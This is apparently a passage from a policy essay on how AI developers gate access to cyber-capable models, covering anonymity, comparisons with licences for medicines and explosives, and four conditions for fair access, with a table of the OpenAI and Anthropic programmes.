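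Whether a delay in access matters depends on whom the customer needs to keep up with. A maintainer needs tools about as good as an attacker's. Attackers who rely on open-weight models are also some months behind, so a slightly older model could be enough for the maintainer. A small testing firm that competes with large security companies needs the newest model, so for that firm repeated temporary restrictions have much the same effect as a permanent one.

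In biology, someone who accepts gates only for a few months would be accepting that they will open before the slower defences are ready.

### Use without identification

Some critics think powerful tools should not require identification at all. They see identity checks as the opposite of democratic access, because whoever runs the checks can use them to favour friends and exclude enemies. No large developer waives identification for every capability, but anyone who publishes an open-weight model allows anonymous use of that model in practice.

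There is a serious case for anonymity. A researcher who analyses spyware on a journalist's phone may be investigating her own government, and a record linking her passport to that work could put her in danger. Even a well-meaning developer may have to hand over that record under a court order. Security researchers also have a long tradition of sharing tools without asking for names. Anyone can download Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, and both penetration testers and criminals do.

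Metasploit mostly exploits flaws that are already public, so a careful organisation can protect itself by patching. Patching doesn't offer that protection against a model that finds unknown flaws and writes exploits for them. As in the earlier screening example, admitting everyone is the best policy only while each attacker can do little harm. It therefore makes sense to let people stay anonymous by default when they ask how a known flaw works, but not when they want help attacking a power grid.

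There are options in between. Personhood credentials could limit anonymous people to one account each, but they can't show that someone has permission to test a system. An organisation that vouches for the spyware researcher may be more useful to her. A university with Anthropic's Defense Access can add users without a new application, so a researcher there might not have to show Anthropic her passport. The university would know who she was, but she might trust it more than Anthropic.

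### Protection without access

Most people will benefit from restricted models without using one. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that one of these models found in Firefox, a shopkeeper in Nairobi gets the same update as an engineer at a Glasswing partner, without having to pay, show a passport or know about the flaw.

This fits OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone, and it is arguably better for the shopkeeper than a login to GPT-6 Cyber, since she does not want to search a browser's code. People routinely rely on specialists in this way, as when they drive over a bridge without inspecting it themselves.

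But the shopkeeper has no say in what gets fixed. OpenAI chose to search Firefox and the Linux kernel, which huge numbers of people depend on. If she keeps her accounts in a program that a few thousand shops in East Africa use, companies with restricted models may never look at it. If she has an old phone that its maker no longer updates, the search could leave her worse off, because attackers can use a published patch to find a flaw that her phone will always have.

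Protection also doesn't give her the other thing Altman and Pachocki promised, the power to pursue her own goals. A patched browser keeps thieves out of her accounts but doesn't help her do anything new.

Maintainers have a little more influence, because they can ask Anthropic to scan their code through OSS Scanner and can tell OpenAI what they protect when they apply for subsidised credits. A public body could extend this influence to hospitals, schools and small businesses by asking which programs they depend on and commissioning scans of the neglected ones. The developer would still control the model, but other people would help choose which programs it scans. Engineers already inspect bridges under a similar arrangement, answering to officials whom voters can remove.

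### Licences for medicines and explosives

Societies already restrict many useful things while still trying to share their benefits. Altman and Pachocki mention driving licences, along with seatbelts and traffic laws, as part of what made cars broadly beneficial. They were describing how society can adapt to AI in general, but the comparison fits access programmes too.

The comparison with driving licences is somewhat unflattering to OpenAI. Anyone old enough can get a licence by passing the test, without being asked whether they will strengthen the country's transport system. OpenAI asks applicants for Daybreak a similar question.

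People can benefit from prescription medicines without being free to buy them. A patient doesn't need a medical degree to get an antibiotic, because a doctor decides whether it is suitable. Anthropic's managed services, in which the customer receives only a report, are similar. Regulators can also loosen the rules as evidence accumulates, as they did in the 1980s by letting British and American pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription. That resembles Altman's promise to relax constraints. But prescriptions mainly protect patients from harming themselves, while a criminal who asks for an exploit intends to harm someone else.

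Explosives are a closer match. A quarry has a good reason to buy them, a bomber can use the same product, and the danger is to other people. Licensing authorities typically check the buyer, the purpose and the storage, and an inspector can count what is left in the quarry's store. Nobody can keep count of exploits this way, because a customer can copy them and ask the model for more. Unlike explosives, a stolen exploit can also be used repeatedly until people install the patch.

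The supply is different too. A government can watch the factories that make explosives, but it can't watch every copy of an open-weight model.

Another difference is that a public authority normally licenses explosives under published laws, and an applicant can often challenge a refusal. The authority doesn't sell the explosives, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell the product, write the rules and judge the applicants. The comparison therefore supports checking people who want dangerous capabilities, but gives much less support to letting the seller run the whole process.

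### Conditions for a fair gate

All of these gates are compatible with a promise that everyone will get some AI. A gate is compatible with the more ambitious promises only if honest people have a realistic way through it or can expect it to open. That requires at least four things.

The developer should publish criteria clear enough for applicants to predict the result. If it refuses someone, it should explain why and let them appeal to a person who wasn't involved in the original decision. The cost should be low enough for a volunteer or a poor hospital to pay, or someone else should cover it. Every restriction should have an expiry date, when the developer must either lift it or publish its reasons for renewing it. This stops a temporary measure from continuing just because nobody has reviewed it, without forcing anyone to release a dangerous capability.

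| Programme | Published criteria | Way to challenge a refusal | Main costs | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Partly | Contact support or reapply | Paid plan, hardware key | None |
| Daybreak Red | Partly | Contact support or reapply | Company account, security controls | None |
| Defense Access and Red Team Access | Mostly | Reapply after seven days | Paid plan, security controls | None |
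| Specialized Access | Anthropic's part only | Reapply after seven days | Company account, the strictest controls | None |

None of the programmes meets all four conditions. Anthropic does best on criteria, since a testing firm can read exactly which accreditations count. OpenAI's technical requirements are clear, but applicants can't tell how much their value to the wider ecosystem counts.

The US government does worst. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials may get access to the models for up to 30 days under the framework. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." In April he had written that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic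 processes, not only by AI companies. The framework gives the government a role, but because it is unpublished, voters have little chance to judge what the government does.

Neither company offers an independent appeal. Anthropic's seven-day rule helps an applicant who can provide better evidence, but not one who thinks the reviewer misread the original evidence. An error at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which disrupted some users' access to Daybreak Blue, shows why this matters. OpenAI apologised and told those who had received an email to verify again and reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In a forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes losing access a day after the welcome email and then failing a new check, though it is unclear whether the same error was responsible. A company that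 knows it has made a mistake should restore access first and ask for any new documents afterwards.

OpenAI's plan to automate these decisions could make appeals more important. An automatic check treats a famous company and an unknown researcher alike, which reduces favouritism. But it will also repeat a mistake for everyone with the same unusual document. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result of its current identity check.

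Cost is a smaller problem for individuals than for organisations. A maintainer needs a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a hardware key that usually costs a few tens of dollars. Using the model can cost far more. Justicz's search for exploits cost $5,000. OpenAI's subsidies could cover these costs for the defenders it selects, but it has not promised more money once the $1 billion runs out.

An expiry date would be the easiest condition to add, but neither company appears to have set one for any tier. OpenAI already expected open-weight rivals when it announced Trusted Access for Cyber, so it could commit to reviewing each restriction within a month of independent testers finding an open-weight model with the same ability. For biology, the developer should also have to consider how much defences have improved, and a scheduled review might well end with another year of restrictions.
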